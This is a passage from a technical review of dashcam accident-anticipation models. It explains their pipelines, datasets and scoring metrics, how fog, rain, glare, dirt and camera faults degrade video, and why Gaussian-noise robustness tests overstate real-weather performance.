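# Dashcam accident anticipation in rain, fog and sensor failure: how performance degrades and why benchmark scores overstate it

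## What accident anticipation models do and how they are scored

Accident anticipation means predicting from dashcam video that a collision is about to happen. Dashcams are cheap and drivers can fit them to old cars, so software that used their footage to warn of a crash a second or two ahead could reach vehicles with no other safety electronics. The survey *Vision-Based Traffic Accident Detection and Anticipation*, by Fang, Qiao and colleagues, traces deep-learning work on dashcam video to Chan and colleagues, who in 2016 published both a model and the first widely used dataset of dashcam accidents. Many later models keep that model's basic structure, and most papers report the same few scores.

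### The task

Bao, Yu and Kong (2020), in *Uncertainty-based Traffic Accident Anticipation with Spatio-Temporal Relational Learning*, give the usual formal definition of the task. At each time step *t*, the model receives only the frames up to *t* and outputs a probability *a*ₜ that an accident will happen later in the video. An alarm sounds the first time *a*ₜ exceeds a fixed threshold. If the alarm sounds at time *t* and the collision begins at time *y*, the warning time is *y* − *t*. If no alarm has sounded by *y*, the model has missed the accident and the warning time is zero.

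Accident anticipation is harder than accident detection because the model must predict a crash using only the footage that precedes it. A detection program has the whole recording and marks when the crash takes place, which helps investigators establish responsibility. Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025), in *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*, point out that a missed accident leaves the driver without help, while a false alarm may cause dangerous sudden braking.

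Many new cars already carry forward collision warning. *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical system as one that uses radar and a camera to calculate the time to collision. In the simplest case, this is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, so a 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres a second leaves two seconds. Such a system needs an object that is already ahead and closing. An anticipation model instead learns from examples what the seconds before a crash look like, without measuring distances. In principle, this lets it respond to a motorcycle drifting towards a lane it has not yet entered. But the model has no second sensor to fall back on when the picture is bad.

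### One frame through the standard pipeline

*A Dynamic Spatial-temporal Attention Network for Early Anticipation of Traffic Accidents* (Karim, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes DSTA, a typical accident anticipation network, in enough detail to follow a single frame from camera to alarm.

An object detector (Faster R-CNN) first draws boxes around the people, bicycles, motorbikes, cars and buses in the frame, and the pipeline keeps the 19 boxes with the highest detection scores. VGG-16, an older image network, then converts the contents of each box and the whole frame into separate feature vectors of 4,096 numbers each. A further layer compresses each vector to 512 numbers. The rest of the model uses only these compressed vectors and has no access to the pixels.

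The network then combines the 19 object vectors into a weighted sum, a single 512-number description of the road users. The weights add up to one, and each depends on the object's own vector and on information carried over from earlier frames. The network joins this description to the vector for the whole frame and passes the resulting 1,024 numbers to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which carries memory between frames. The GRU combines the new frame with a weighted summary of the past half second, using two gates that control how much old information to keep and how much new information to let in. Two final layers turn the result into the probability of an accident, and the process repeats for the next frame.

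Karim and colleagues give two examples of a model's output. In one five-second clip, several motorcycles head into the path of a car, and the predicted accident probability reaches a threshold of 0.5 at frame 54 of 100, 1.75 seconds before the collision. In another, a yellow car and a motorcycle collide some way from the camera, and the model misses the accident because the probability never reaches 0.5.

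Training needs a label for every frame, and the standard labelling method is crude. It treats every frame of an accident video as a positive example, even those in which nothing has yet gone wrong, and gives the early frames less weight. In DSTA, a frame *s* seconds before the collision gets the weight e⁻ˢ, which is 1 at the collision, 0.37 one second before it and 0.05 three seconds before it. In *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2025) argue that this labelling causes unreliable learning and false alarms.

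Bad weather or a dirty lens can affect this pipeline in two ways. The detector may miss a vehicle, so the vehicle's vector never reaches the GRU. Or the detector may find the vehicle, but VGG-16 turns the blurred or greyed-out image into a different vector from the one it would produce on a clear day. Training can't correct either fault in the detector or VGG-16, because researchers usually compute the features once, in advance, and train only the later layers. For their main tests, Karim and colleagues used feature files distributed by the makers of the datasets instead of running the detector themselves. In their survey, Fang and colleagues also name severe conditions as a weakness of designs that must find the road users first.

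### Models that learn from the video directly

Newer designs drop the detector. *VAGNet* (Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan, 2026) feeds the current frame and the 15 before it into VideoMAE-V2, a large network that others had already trained on general video, to get one vector of 768 numbers for the scene. VideoMAE-V2 is kept frozen, so the model still learns from fixed features, but these now cover movement as well as appearance.

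Goldshmidt and colleagues went further with BADAS by continuing to train every layer of V-JEPA2, a video network from Meta, on dashcam clips that included collisions. This choice mattered more than any other in their design. Training the whole network instead of keeping the video network frozen raised average precision (a score between 0 and 1, explained below) from 0.707 to 0.928. *Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) scaled the same approach up to 178,500 labelled videos.

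Other teams changed what the model has to predict. Zhao and colleagues' network outputs 20 scores, one for each tenth of a second over the next two seconds. During training, only the score for the true moment of the crash is labelled 1. In *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation*, Hicsonmez, Çakar and colleagues (2026) train their model to match a risk curve that stays at zero until two seconds before the collision and then climbs to one.

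An end-to-end model can in principle learn to handle rain if its training footage contains rain, whereas a model built on fixed features can only learn to work around the rain's effects on those features.

### The datasets

Published scores come from a small number of video collections.

| Dataset | Clips | Length | With accident | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 1,750 | 5 s | 620 | 1,130 |
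| CCD | 4,500 | 5 s | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| A3D | 1,500 | 2 to 21 s | 1,500 | 0 |
| DADA-2000 | 2,000 | about 11 s on average | 2,000 | 0 |
| DoTA | 4,677 | about 16 s on average | 4,677 | 0 |
| CAP (part of MM-AU) | 11,727 | about 187 frames on average | 11,727 | 0 |
| Nexar, training set | 1,500 | about 40 s | 750 | 750 |
| Nexar, test set | 1,344 | about 10 s | 672 | 672 |

DAD is the 2016 dataset of Chan and colleagues, filmed in six Taiwanese cities, and every accident in it falls in the last half second of the clip. Bao and colleagues assembled CCD from YouTube crash videos and normal driving clips from BDD100K, a general driving dataset. Yao, Xu and colleagues made A3D for accident detection in *Unsupervised Traffic Accident Detection in First-Person Videos* (2019), using a YouTube channel of East Asian dashcam footage. Anticipation papers use a smaller version of A3D, for which Bao and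 colleagues kept only the 587 clips where the camera car is not involved in the accident and resampled each to 100 frames. Yao, Xu and colleagues later extended A3D into DoTA.

*DADA-2000* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2019) covers 54 kinds of accident and includes data on where people looked as they watched the footage. MM-AU combines DADA-2000 with the much larger CAP. The Nexar clips come from the dashcam company Nexar, whose cameras save a recording when they detect hard braking or sudden acceleration. Of the 750 positive training clips, 350 are near-collisions. Clip counts vary slightly between papers. Moura and colleagues, for example, list 4,990 for DoTA and 1,962 for DADA-2000.

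Four of the collections contain no accident-free clips, so researchers measure false alarms on stretches of normal driving cut from the earlier part of the accident videos.

### Recall, precision, false alarms and warning time

Six invented five-second clips illustrate how the scores work. Clips A and C contain a collision at 4.5 seconds, and the other four show normal driving. The table gives the highest probability a model outputs in each clip (before the collision, if there is one) and the result at two alarm thresholds.

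| Clip | Content | Highest score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | collision | 0.9 | alarm 2.0 s before | alarm 1.0 s before |
| B | normal | 0.7 | false alarm | silent |
| C | collision | 0.6 | alarm 0.5 s before | missed |
| D | normal | 0.4 | silent | silent |
| E | normal | 0.3 | silent | silent |
| F | normal | 0.1 | silent | silent |

**Recall** is the share of accident clips that get an alarm. It is 2 out of 2 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1 out of 2 at 0.8. **Precision** is the share of alarms that are right, which is 2 out of 3 at 0.5 and 1 out of 1 at 0.8. The **false alarm rate**, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of normal clips that set off an alarm. It is 1 out of 4 at 0.5 and 0 out of 4 at 0.8. A driver would care more about false alarms per hour of driving. Zhao and colleagues regard more than one false alarm a minute as unacceptable.

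**Time-to-accident** (TTA) is the time between the first alarm and the collision. At a threshold of 0.5, the two accident clips have TTAs of 2.0 and 0.5 seconds, an average of 1.25. At 0.8, they have TTAs of 1.0 and 0 seconds, an average of 0.5. **Mean time-to-accident** (mTTA) also averages over thresholds, so with just these two it would be about 0.88 seconds. A real evaluation uses many thresholds between 0 and 1. The lowest produce very long warning times because the alarm sounds almost at once, even in normal clips, which is why Bao and colleagues call a high TTA meaningless unless precision is also high.

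**Average precision** (AP) sums up precision and recall in one number that does not depend on the choice of threshold. Starting from the highest score, one lowers the threshold clip by clip, and each time recall goes up one multiplies the increase by the precision at that point:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

In the example, clip A ranks first and raises recall from 0 to 0.5 at a precision of 1, which contributes 0.5. Clip B is a false alarm and leaves recall unchanged. Clip C raises recall from 0.5 to 1 at a precision of 2/3, which contributes 0.33. The AP is the sum, 0.83. A model that ranked both collisions above all the normal clips would score 1.0.

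Papers apply this formula differently. Bao and colleagues count single frames and label every frame of an accident video as positive, while Karim and colleagues define precision and recall over whole videos. For the Nexar challenge, Moura and colleagues cut the test clips to end 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event, compute AP separately for each group, and average the three. The 2026 version of BADAS scores 0.940 on that measure, with a false alarm rate of 4.6%.

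### What a model without any skill would score

An AP is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless model would get on the same clips. Suppose a model gives all six clips the same score. Depending on the threshold, it raises either no alarms or six, of which two are right. Recall jumps from 0 to 1 at a precision of 2/6, so the AP is 0.33. This equals the base rate, which is the share of accident clips in the set.

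A model that scores clips at random also gets an AP near the base rate. Its scores are unrelated to the content, so the clips above any threshold are a random sample of the whole set, and about a third of them will contain an accident. Precision therefore stays near the base rate at every level of recall, and so does the area under the curve. In very small sets, chance raises the AP, which is 0.53 when averaged over every possible ranking of the six clips. This difference shrinks quickly as the set grows. DAD's test set has 165 accident clips among 466, a base rate of 0.35, and the same calculation gives a random model an AP of 0.36.

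Chance AP is therefore about 0.35 on DAD, 0.33 on CCD and 0.50 on Nexar, so raw AP values can't be compared across datasets without allowing for these differences. For example, Karim and colleagues report an AP of 0.56 for DSTA on DAD. In the first BADAS paper, Goldshmidt and colleagues ran DSTA on a version of DoTA with 327 accident clips and 40 normal ones, where it scored 0.92. The higher score is almost no evidence of skill, because chance on that set is 0.89.

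Another common score, the **area under the ROC curve** (AUC), does not have this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen accident clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing gives 0.5 regardless of the mix of clips. DSTA had an AUC of 0.55 on the same DoTA clips.

Zhao and colleagues restrict the AUC further, to the part of the curve where the false alarm rate is at most 10%. This gives the average recall within that limit, and random guessing would score about 0.05. Hicsonmez and colleagues use the same measure, and their model's score on CAP falls quickly as the prediction is made earlier, from 0.887 at the moment of impact to 0.465 one second before it and 0.201 a second and a half before it.

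All of these scores are averages over the footage in a test set. Moura and colleagues labelled the weather in every Nexar clip but one and found that clear skies were the most common condition. If only a few clips in such a set are foggy, a model could lose most of its skill in fog and still get an excellent AP. A score of 0.94 therefore may not reflect how the same model performs in heavy rain, in fog or with a failing camera.

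## What rain, fog, dirt and camera faults do to the video

To predict a collision, a model has to detect the other road user, and the best evidence after that is how that road user's image changes. If two vehicles on a collision course hold their speed and direction, each stays at the same bearing from the other, so on the dashcam video the other vehicle hardly moves sideways but gets bigger. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide spans 45 pixels at a distance of 40 metres. At a closing speed of 25 metres a second, it spans 48 pixels a tenth of a second later, so the model has to detect a change of three pixels. Brake lights, lane markings and the shape of the junction add context. Each kind of bad weather or camera fault damages only some of this evidence.

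### Fog

Fog droplets scatter light from a distant car out of the camera's line of sight, and they scatter daylight from everywhere else into it. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) calls the light that survives the trip direct transmission and the added glow airlight. A standard equation, Koschmieder's law, combines the two for each pixel:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

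I is the brightness the camera records, and J is the brightness it would record in clear air. A, the atmospheric light, is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission t, between 0 and 1, is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It depends on the distance d to the object in metres and on the attenuation coefficient β, which is larger in thicker fog.

Fog adds nearly the same glow to a car and the road beside it because they are at nearly the same distance from the camera. The glow cancels in the difference between their brightnesses, I₁ − I₂ = (J₁ − J₂)·t, where I is the brightness the camera records, J is the brightness without fog, and t is the fraction of light that gets through the fog. Because t falls exponentially with distance, so does the contrast that makes the car stand out.

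*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) defines visibility as the distance at which fog leaves an object with only 5% of the contrast it would have in clear air. Setting t to 0.05 gives a visibility of −ln(0.05)/β, or about 3/β. Meteorologists call it fog when visibility is below one kilometre, which *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) converts to a β of at least 0.003 per metre.

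The same equation can be used to calculate how early a warning can come. If a detector needs at least 20% of an object's clear-air contrast to find it, solving exp(−βd) = 0.2 gives a maximum detection distance of d = 1.61/β, or about 0.54 times the visibility distance. The last column below assumes a closing speed of 25 metres a second (90 km/h).

| Visibility | β per metre | Farthest distance with 20% contrast | Time to collision |
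|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.01 | 161 m | 6.4 s |
| 150 m | 0.02 | 81 m | 3.2 s |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 54 m | 2.1 s |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 27 m | 1.1 s |

The 20% is only an assumption. A detector that needed only 10% would gain about 40% more distance, which raises the last figure to 1.5 seconds. Even that would leave the driver too little room to stop, because a car braking at 7 m/s² from 90 km/h needs about 45 metres, not counting reaction time. A better network can approach this limit but can't pass it, because no model can detect a hazard from evidence that isn't in the image.

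Fog does much less harm at close range. In 50-metre visibility, a motorcycle 10 metres away still has 55% of its contrast, but an oncoming car or a stationary queue becomes visible to the model later. Fog also reduces colour, because its droplets scatter all visible wavelengths about equally, which shifts everything towards grey. Mohamed and Huang found nearly equal amounts of red, green and blue in the atmospheric light of more than 2,000 real foggy photographs.

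Fog can hurt a detector by removing information from the image or by making the image unfamiliar. Panwar and colleagues could separate the two effects because they simulated the same drives with and without fog. A detector trained on clear images found 62% of the labelled vehicles in clear air, 56% when visibility was 165 metres, 44% at 100 metres and 25% at 50 metres. Its precision fell much less, from 0.81 to 0.69 in the thickest fog, so most of the new errors were misses.

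Detectors trained on foggy images found 64%, 67% and 59%. Most of the loss therefore came from a distribution shift that training could correct. The fog-trained detector fell short of the clear-weather result only in the thickest fog, where visibility was less than the 100 metres within which vehicles were labelled. Removing the fog with software before running a detector trained on clear images worked less well. The best of three programs recovered between a third and a half of the lost accuracy.

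Real fog may cause more trouble than simulated fog. Simulated fog is perfectly even and uses a constant atmospheric light A, which *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) describes as generally valid only by day. Half of the FogDrive scenes are at night, when headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly.

### Falling rain

Most raindrops in a dashcam picture are too small to see individually. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* that at 50 mm of rain an hour, only 1.24% of drops cover a pixel or more. The rest act together like thin fog. The paper's transmission formula is exp(−0.312·R^0.67·d), where R is the rainfall in millimetres an hour and d is the distance in kilometres.

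By this formula, rain in the air reduces contrast much less than fog does. When rain falls at 50 mm an hour, visibility is still about 700 metres, and a car 80 metres away keeps 71% of its contrast. The same car keeps 20% in the fog described above, where visibility is 150 metres.

The nearer drops turn into streaks. A raindrop can fall at 10 metres a second, so it travels 30 centimetres during a 30-millisecond exposure. The drop acts as a tiny wide-angle lens, gathering light from about 165 degrees of its surroundings, often including the sky, which makes the streak brighter than the background. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, note that streaks show up only against darker backgrounds. Streaks are also faint, because each drop crosses a pixel in far less than the exposure time, as *GTAV-NightRain* (2022) explains. Each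 streak appears in a single frame, an observation that *Is it Raining Outside?* (2019) credits to the early work of Garg and Nayar. Rain-removal programs exploit this property.

Rain streaks mainly disturb the motion cue, because many programs measure motion by matching small patches between consecutive frames, and a streak in one frame has no match in the next. In *RobustSpring* (2025), a test of motion estimation, rain covered about 90% of the pixels, but excluding those pixels lowered the measured error by at most 5%, so the estimates were nearly as bad in the pixels without rain.

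Evidence on whether rain harms object detection is mixed. *A Study on the Impact of Rain on Object Detection* (2025) reports a controlled test in which rain fell between the camera and its targets. The rain had more effect at larger distances, as expected from the physics, and the size of the effect varied between models. But *Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications* (2025) compared rainy and dry images in BDD100K and found no overall harm, with some models doing slightly better in the rain.

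One likely reason is that the rain was light, which is how Yang, Zhang and Wang class BDD100K's rain in *ERF*. The BDD100K comparison also found more localisation errors in the rain, meaning boxes that were slightly misplaced or the wrong size. A box that is three pixels too wide may barely change a detection score. An error of that size can matter for anticipation, because the approaching car in the opening example grows by only three pixels in a tenth of a second.

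### Water on the windscreen, and spray

A dashcam films through the windscreen, and water on the glass degrades the video more than rain in the air does. Yang and colleagues filmed from inside a car in Singapore during four spells of what the World Meteorological Organization calls violent rain, more than 50 mm an hour. In light rain they saw wet roads and a few scattered drops. In heavy rain the drops were large and dense but still had clear edges. In violent rain the drops merged into sheets of running water of uneven thickness, which bent light differently across the glass. In some frames, the road, pavement and buildings were indistinguishable.

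Wipers help only briefly. They leave a thin film of water that blurs the area they have just cleared, and in violent rain new drops land on it almost at once. The blade also blocks part of the view as it passes. The picture therefore improves and worsens with each wipe, and any cue that a model tracks over half a second may span a wipe.

Drops are close to the lens and out of focus, so they distort what lies behind them. According to *M2GAN* (2021), objects seen through such drops look bigger and rounder, with blurred outlines. This matters because a model needs an object's apparent size to judge its approach. Drops also stay still in the picture, or slide slowly down it, while the traffic behind them moves. The motion-tracking program in *Optical Flow based Visual Potential Field for Autonomous Driving* (2020) began to follow the drops on the windscreen once it rained, and it lost track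 of the scene whenever the wipers ran.

The effect on a detector depends heavily on where the water is. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) laid five different images of drops over clear street photographs and tested six detectors on them. FastBox's average precision for boxes around cars fell from 0.87 to 0.71 on average, and to 0.38 with the worst overlay. The detectors are older, and a pasted image doesn't bend light as a real drop does, so the spread between overlays is more informative than the exact figures.

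Tyres throw up a spray of fine droplets that acts like a patch of dense fog travelling with the vehicle ahead. It hides that vehicle's brake lights and anything alongside it. The spray also coats the following car's windscreen, often with dirty water.

### Glare, darkness and motion blur

Each pixel can record only so much light. Once the low sun or an oncoming headlight exceeds that limit, the pixel shows pure white, and no later processing can recover the difference between a car and the sky. Bright light also bounces between the elements of the lens and leaves a row of coloured spots, called flare. When Ceccarelli and Secci added flare to their photographs, FastBox's score dropped from 0.87 to 0.60, and the score of another single-camera detector, SqueezeDet+, dropped from 0.89 to 0.57. Sun glare lasts until the road bends, while headlight glare may last a few seconds but covers the oncoming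 car.

Video shot at night is noisy because each pixel collects few photons. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N, so a bright pixel with 10,000 photons varies by about 1% and a dark one with 100 varies by about 10%. The camera can amplify the signal, which also amplifies the noise, or keep the shutter open longer.

A longer exposure causes motion blur. A motorcycle that crosses the road at 10 metres a second, 20 metres ahead, moves 30 centimetres during a 30-millisecond exposure and smears across 15 pixels of the camera in the opening example. Blur weakens the edges that detectors rely on. Ceccarelli and Secci found that at one fairly strong blur setting no detector scored above 0.6, even though a person could still make out the vehicles. A vehicle on a steady collision course blurs less than one that crosses the view, because it barely moves across the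 picture, but a bumpy road or a turn blurs the whole picture.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) shows that a detector set up for clear days misses more objects at night. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. The target was to miss no more than 20% of objects. With the threshold that achieved this on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Lowering the threshold enough to meet the target at night produced between 43 and 117 false boxes per image.

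Dozens of false boxes in a frame would be a serious problem for the standard anticipation pipeline. It keeps only the 19 highest-scoring boxes in each frame, so some false boxes could displace the boxes around real road users.

### Dirt and camera faults

Dirt on the glass appears to have little effect in detection tests. In Ceccarelli and Secci's test, FastBox's average precision fell from 0.87 to 0.86 over 36 dirt overlays, and it was 0.78 with the worst overlay. Condensation and ice, which can cover most of the lens, severely affected all six detectors.

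But the average includes every car in every photograph, and most of those cars weren't behind the dirt. Anticipation depends on seeing one particular road user, and on a steady collision course that road user stays in the same place in the picture. A spot of dirt there can hide them for most of the approach. If the spot blocks three degrees of the view, it can completely cover a 1.8-metre-wide car until it is about 34 metres away. At a closing speed of 25 metres a second, that leaves 1.4 seconds before the collision. The pillars beside the windscreen can hide a car from the driver in the same way.

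Translucent dirt softens and dims what is behind it without blocking it. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds scratches, drops, dirt and soiling to driving images at several strengths.

Some electronic faults produce images that people can interpret easily but networks can't. Ceccarelli and Secci simulated a failed colour filter, which removes the colour and leaves the shapes. The average precision of the four single-camera detectors dropped below 0.10. None of them had been trained on images with colour changes.

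To save space, common video formats discard fine, low-contrast detail first, the kind that makes up a distant car in fog. They also store a complete picture only occasionally and record just the changes in between, so an error can persist until the next complete picture. Rain and night-time noise change the whole picture in every frame, which gives the encoder more to store in the same number of bits, so it discards even more detail.

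Cameras can also stop delivering frames. *MSC-Bench* (2025) distinguishes a camera crash, in which the images stop, from lost frames, which go missing at random. Researchers usually study these failures on cars with several cameras. *RESBev* (2026), for example, represents a crashed camera with a black image and replaces a lost frame with one from another camera, which a car with a single dashcam does not have.

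A frozen picture may be worse than a black one, because each frame looks normal but all movement seems to stop. If the picture freezes for a quarter of a second when a car is 40 metres away and closing at 25 metres a second, the car jumps from 45 to 53 pixels wide when the video resumes. If every second frame is dropped without being flagged, a recurrent network that measures time only by counting frames will process traffic as if it were moving at twice its real speed, which could make ordinary driving look like an emergency.

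### Hidden road users and roadworks

Even a perfect picture can lack the evidence a model needs. Parked vans, hedges, bends and the crests of hills hide road users as fog does, but the road users come into view suddenly rather than gradually. If a child steps out from behind a van 12 metres ahead of a car doing 30 km/h, the car is 1.4 seconds away when the child first appears. A program that checks image quality would find nothing wrong, and a model can at most learn that such places are risky.

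Roadworks change the scene itself. Cones push traffic towards the oncoming lane, people stand on the carriageway, and old lane markings contradict new ones. A model that has learned to associate small gaps with crashes may raise false alarms throughout the roadworks. It may also miss real hazards, because the detector in a pipeline such as DSTA detects only people and four kinds of vehicle. A barrier or digger outside those classes gets no bounding box, so only the vector for the whole frame can represent it.

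### How random noise differs from real degradation

Gaussian noise is the simplest way to degrade an image in the laboratory. It adds a random number n to each pixel's original value J, giving I = J + n. Each n comes separately from a bell curve with a fixed spread. RESBev sets the spread at 10%, 20% or 30% of the range between the darkest and brightest values in the image. Researchers have also tested anticipation models with this noise. The table compares Gaussian noise with the degradations above.

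| Degradation | Depends on distance | How long it lasts | Depends on brightness | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | yes, strongly | minutes to hours | yes, pulls everything towards the fog's own brightness | whole picture, far areas most |
| Fog-like rain | yes, weakly | minutes to hours | yes, as fog | whole picture, far areas most |
| Rain streaks | no | one frame | yes, visible on dark backgrounds | thin lines |
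| Drops on the windscreen | no | until the next wipe | yes, drops gather light from the sky | patches |
| Spray | yes, thickest behind the vehicle ahead | seconds | yes, as fog | a moving region |
| Glare | no | seconds to minutes | yes | region around the light |
| Low light | yes, beyond the headlights' reach | hours | yes | dark regions |
| Motion blur | yes, near objects blur more | as long as the movement | indirectly, through exposure time | moving objects or whole picture |
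| Dirt | no | until someone cleans it | slightly, sunlit dirt glows | fixed patches |
| Compression | indirectly, small distant objects suffer | until the next complete picture | indirectly, through contrast | blocks |
| Lost or frozen frames | no | one frame or many | no | whole picture |
| **Gaussian noise** | **no** | **one frame** | **no** | **every pixel separately** |

The equation for Gaussian noise has no distance term, and the size of n doesn't depend on J. Each frame gets new values, so the errors don't carry over from one frame to the next. The noise covers the whole picture, but neighbouring pixels get unrelated errors.

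Image networks and recurrent memories both do a good deal of averaging, which reduces camera noise when the errors are independent between pixels and frames. Averaging ten frames of a still scene, or half a second of video at 20 frames a second, cuts the noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Averaging a patch of ten by ten pixels cuts it tenfold. Averaging can't restore what fog or dirt removes, because fog takes the same share of a distant car's contrast in every frame and a dirt spot always hides the same part of the view.

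Noise tests can still show that a detector is sensitive to unfamiliar input, as when added noise steadily lowered the scores of Ceccarelli and Secci's detectors. Added noise is also fairly similar to photon noise at night. But a model could pass a noise test and still fail in fog. Testing how models handle corruption that persists across frames requires continuous video, such as the 128-frame driving clips in *DRIVE-C* (2026), which cover 12 types of corruption and come with matching clean versions.

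### From a bad frame to a wrong alarm

An image fault affects the alarm only through the model's memory, as a much simplified example shows. The detector outputs 1 in each frame where it finds the dangerous vehicle and 0 where it doesn't. The memory starts at 0, and with each frame it keeps 80% of its old value and adds 20% of the new output. The alarm sounds when the memory exceeds 0.5. The results below assume 20 frames a second.

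| What the detector outputs | What the memory does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| finds the vehicle in every frame | reaches 0.59 at frame 4 | alarm on time |
| finds it in every second frame | first passes 0.5 at frame 11 | alarm 0.35 s late |
| finds it in every third frame | never exceeds 0.41 | no alarm |
| false detection that lasts 3 frames | peaks at 0.49 | no alarm |
| false detection that lasts 4 frames | reaches 0.59 | false alarm |

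A flickering detection can delay an alarm or suppress it, depending on how often the detector loses the vehicle. A false detection matters much more if it persists. *Driving Video Retrieval for Complex Queries with Structured Grounding* (2026) treats these patterns as separate faults when it tests a video search system. It removes detections at random or in one continuous block, adds false detections that last one to five frames, and interrupts an object's track for 10 or 20 frames, after which the object returns with a new identity. The last fault is especially relevant to accident anticipation, because a vehicle with a new identity has no recorded history of approaching.

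A real gated recurrent unit is more flexible than this example. Its gates could learn to retain information about a hazard while the view is blocked, but training does little to teach them this if detections rarely drop out in the footage. In models that read a fixed window of frames, a frame's influence ends more abruptly. If the window holds 16 frames, a single bad frame affects 16 successive predictions and none after that.

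Direct evidence that bad frames contaminate a model's memory comes from road mapping rather than accident anticipation. *ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) maps the road around a vehicle from six cameras and a satellite image, in versions with and without memory of earlier frames. With all cameras working, the version with memory scored 54.9 out of 100 and the version without it scored 47.3. Memory still helped when only the front camera failed (50.3 against 44.2), but it lowered the score when all six went black (32.9 against 40.1). Kim and colleagues traced this to blank frames that had entered the memory and corrupted its recent history. The figures won't carry over to anticipation, because roads stay still while traffic moves. But a car with one dashcam loses its whole view when that camera fails, which is closer to the case where all six cameras failed.

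Bad weather can also shift the model's output without any missed detection. Wet glass changes the feature vectors in every frame, so the predicted probability may stay slightly higher or lower than on a dry day. If it stays just above the alarm threshold, the alarm sounds in normal traffic, and if it stays well below, a real hazard has to raise it further to trigger the alarm. Taylor and colleagues point out that weather persists for minutes, so these errors don't average out over a drive. The driver may get repeated false alarms, or no alarm at all, until the shower ends.

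## Experiments that add artificial noise to anticipation models

Four recent papers test accident anticipation models on deliberately degraded input. Three add random noise and measure the effect on average precision (AP) and mean time-to-accident (mTTA) across a whole test set. The fourth degrades a single clip in four ways. Scores fell only slightly in most tests, and most of the papers conclude that their models would cope with bad weather and failing sensors. The experiments don't support so strong a conclusion, partly because of how the researchers added the noise and partly because of the datasets.

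Researchers at the University of Macau wrote three of the papers, and the fourth tests CRASH, an earlier model by some of the same people. All the models use feature vectors from VGG-16, an older image network. The results therefore cover one family of designs, not newer end-to-end models such as BADAS.

### Why researchers add noise

In *ROAR*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit case for adding noise. They argue that published scores are too optimistic because many accident datasets come from near-ideal conditions. They add noise of varying strength, aiming to simulate "fog, heavy rain, or poor visibility" as well as sensor failures.

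*Predict and Resist* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2025) argues that rain, glare, dirt and motion blur make any single frame unreliable, but that a model that collects weak signals over many frames may still find the pattern. *SECURE* (Wang, Wang and Lai, 2026) starts from the more general requirement that a small change in the input should cause only a small change in the predicted probability.

Experimenters can also set the strength of artificial noise exactly and compare each noisy clip with the clean original. They can add noise to stored feature vectors even when the video is no longer available.

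### How far the scores fell

These papers give AP as a percentage, so 95.3 means 0.953 on the scale used so far. Liu, Guan and colleagues tested ROAR on the A3D dataset with Gaussian noise at six strengths.

| Noise variance | AP | AP points lost | mTTA (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.3 | – | 3.73 |
| 0.1 | 94.6 | 0.7 | 3.27 |
| 0.2 | 94.6 | 0.7 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 94.9 | 0.4 | 3.32 |
| 1.5 | 93.9 | 1.4 | 3.99 |
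| 5 | 93.5 | 1.8 | 3.33 |
| 20 | 92.3 | 3.0 | 3.32 |

The warning time showed no consistent trend as noise increased. It was shortest at a variance of 0.2 and longest at 1.5, where it was longer than without added noise. The strength of the noise is uncertain because the table gives variances while the text refers to standard deviations. The strongest noise has a standard deviation of 4.5 if the table is right and 20 if the text is right.

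Liu, Rao and colleagues tested their model on two datasets with two kinds of noise. Impulse noise replaced 10% to 50% of the values, chosen at random, with extreme ones, similar to the effect of faulty pixels on a sensor.

| Noise | CCD: AP | CCD: mTTA (s) | A3D: AP | A3D: mTTA (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.8 | 4.29 | 95.7 | 4.60 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 99.6 | 4.00 | 94.3 | 4.10 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 99.6 | 4.04 | 95.3 | 4.23 |
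| Gaussian, σ = 5 | 99.6 | 4.35 | 95.2 | 3.98 |
| Gaussian, σ = 10 | 98.0 | 3.43 | 92.9 | 3.97 |
| Gaussian, σ = 20 | 91.6 | 3.05 | 92.9 | 3.96 |
| impulse, 10% | 99.5 | 4.54 | 95.3 | 4.06 |
| impulse, 20% | 99.6 | 4.33 | 95.7 | 4.37 |
| impulse, 30% | 99.2 | 4.22 | 93.1 | 3.60 |
| impulse, 50% | 98.0 | 3.38 | 91.6 | 3.79 |

On CCD, AP hardly changed up to σ = 10, then dropped by more than six points between σ = 10 and σ = 20. The warning time (mTTA) had already fallen by a fifth at σ = 10, when AP was still 98.0.

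Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in CRASH when they added Gaussian noise to its features. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 reduced AP on CCD only from 99.5 to 99.2, but it reduced mTTA from 4.55 to 3.97 seconds. This can happen because AP depends only on the order of the scores. If noise lowers every clip's score by a similar amount, the order stays the same, but the probability takes longer to reach a fixed alarm threshold.

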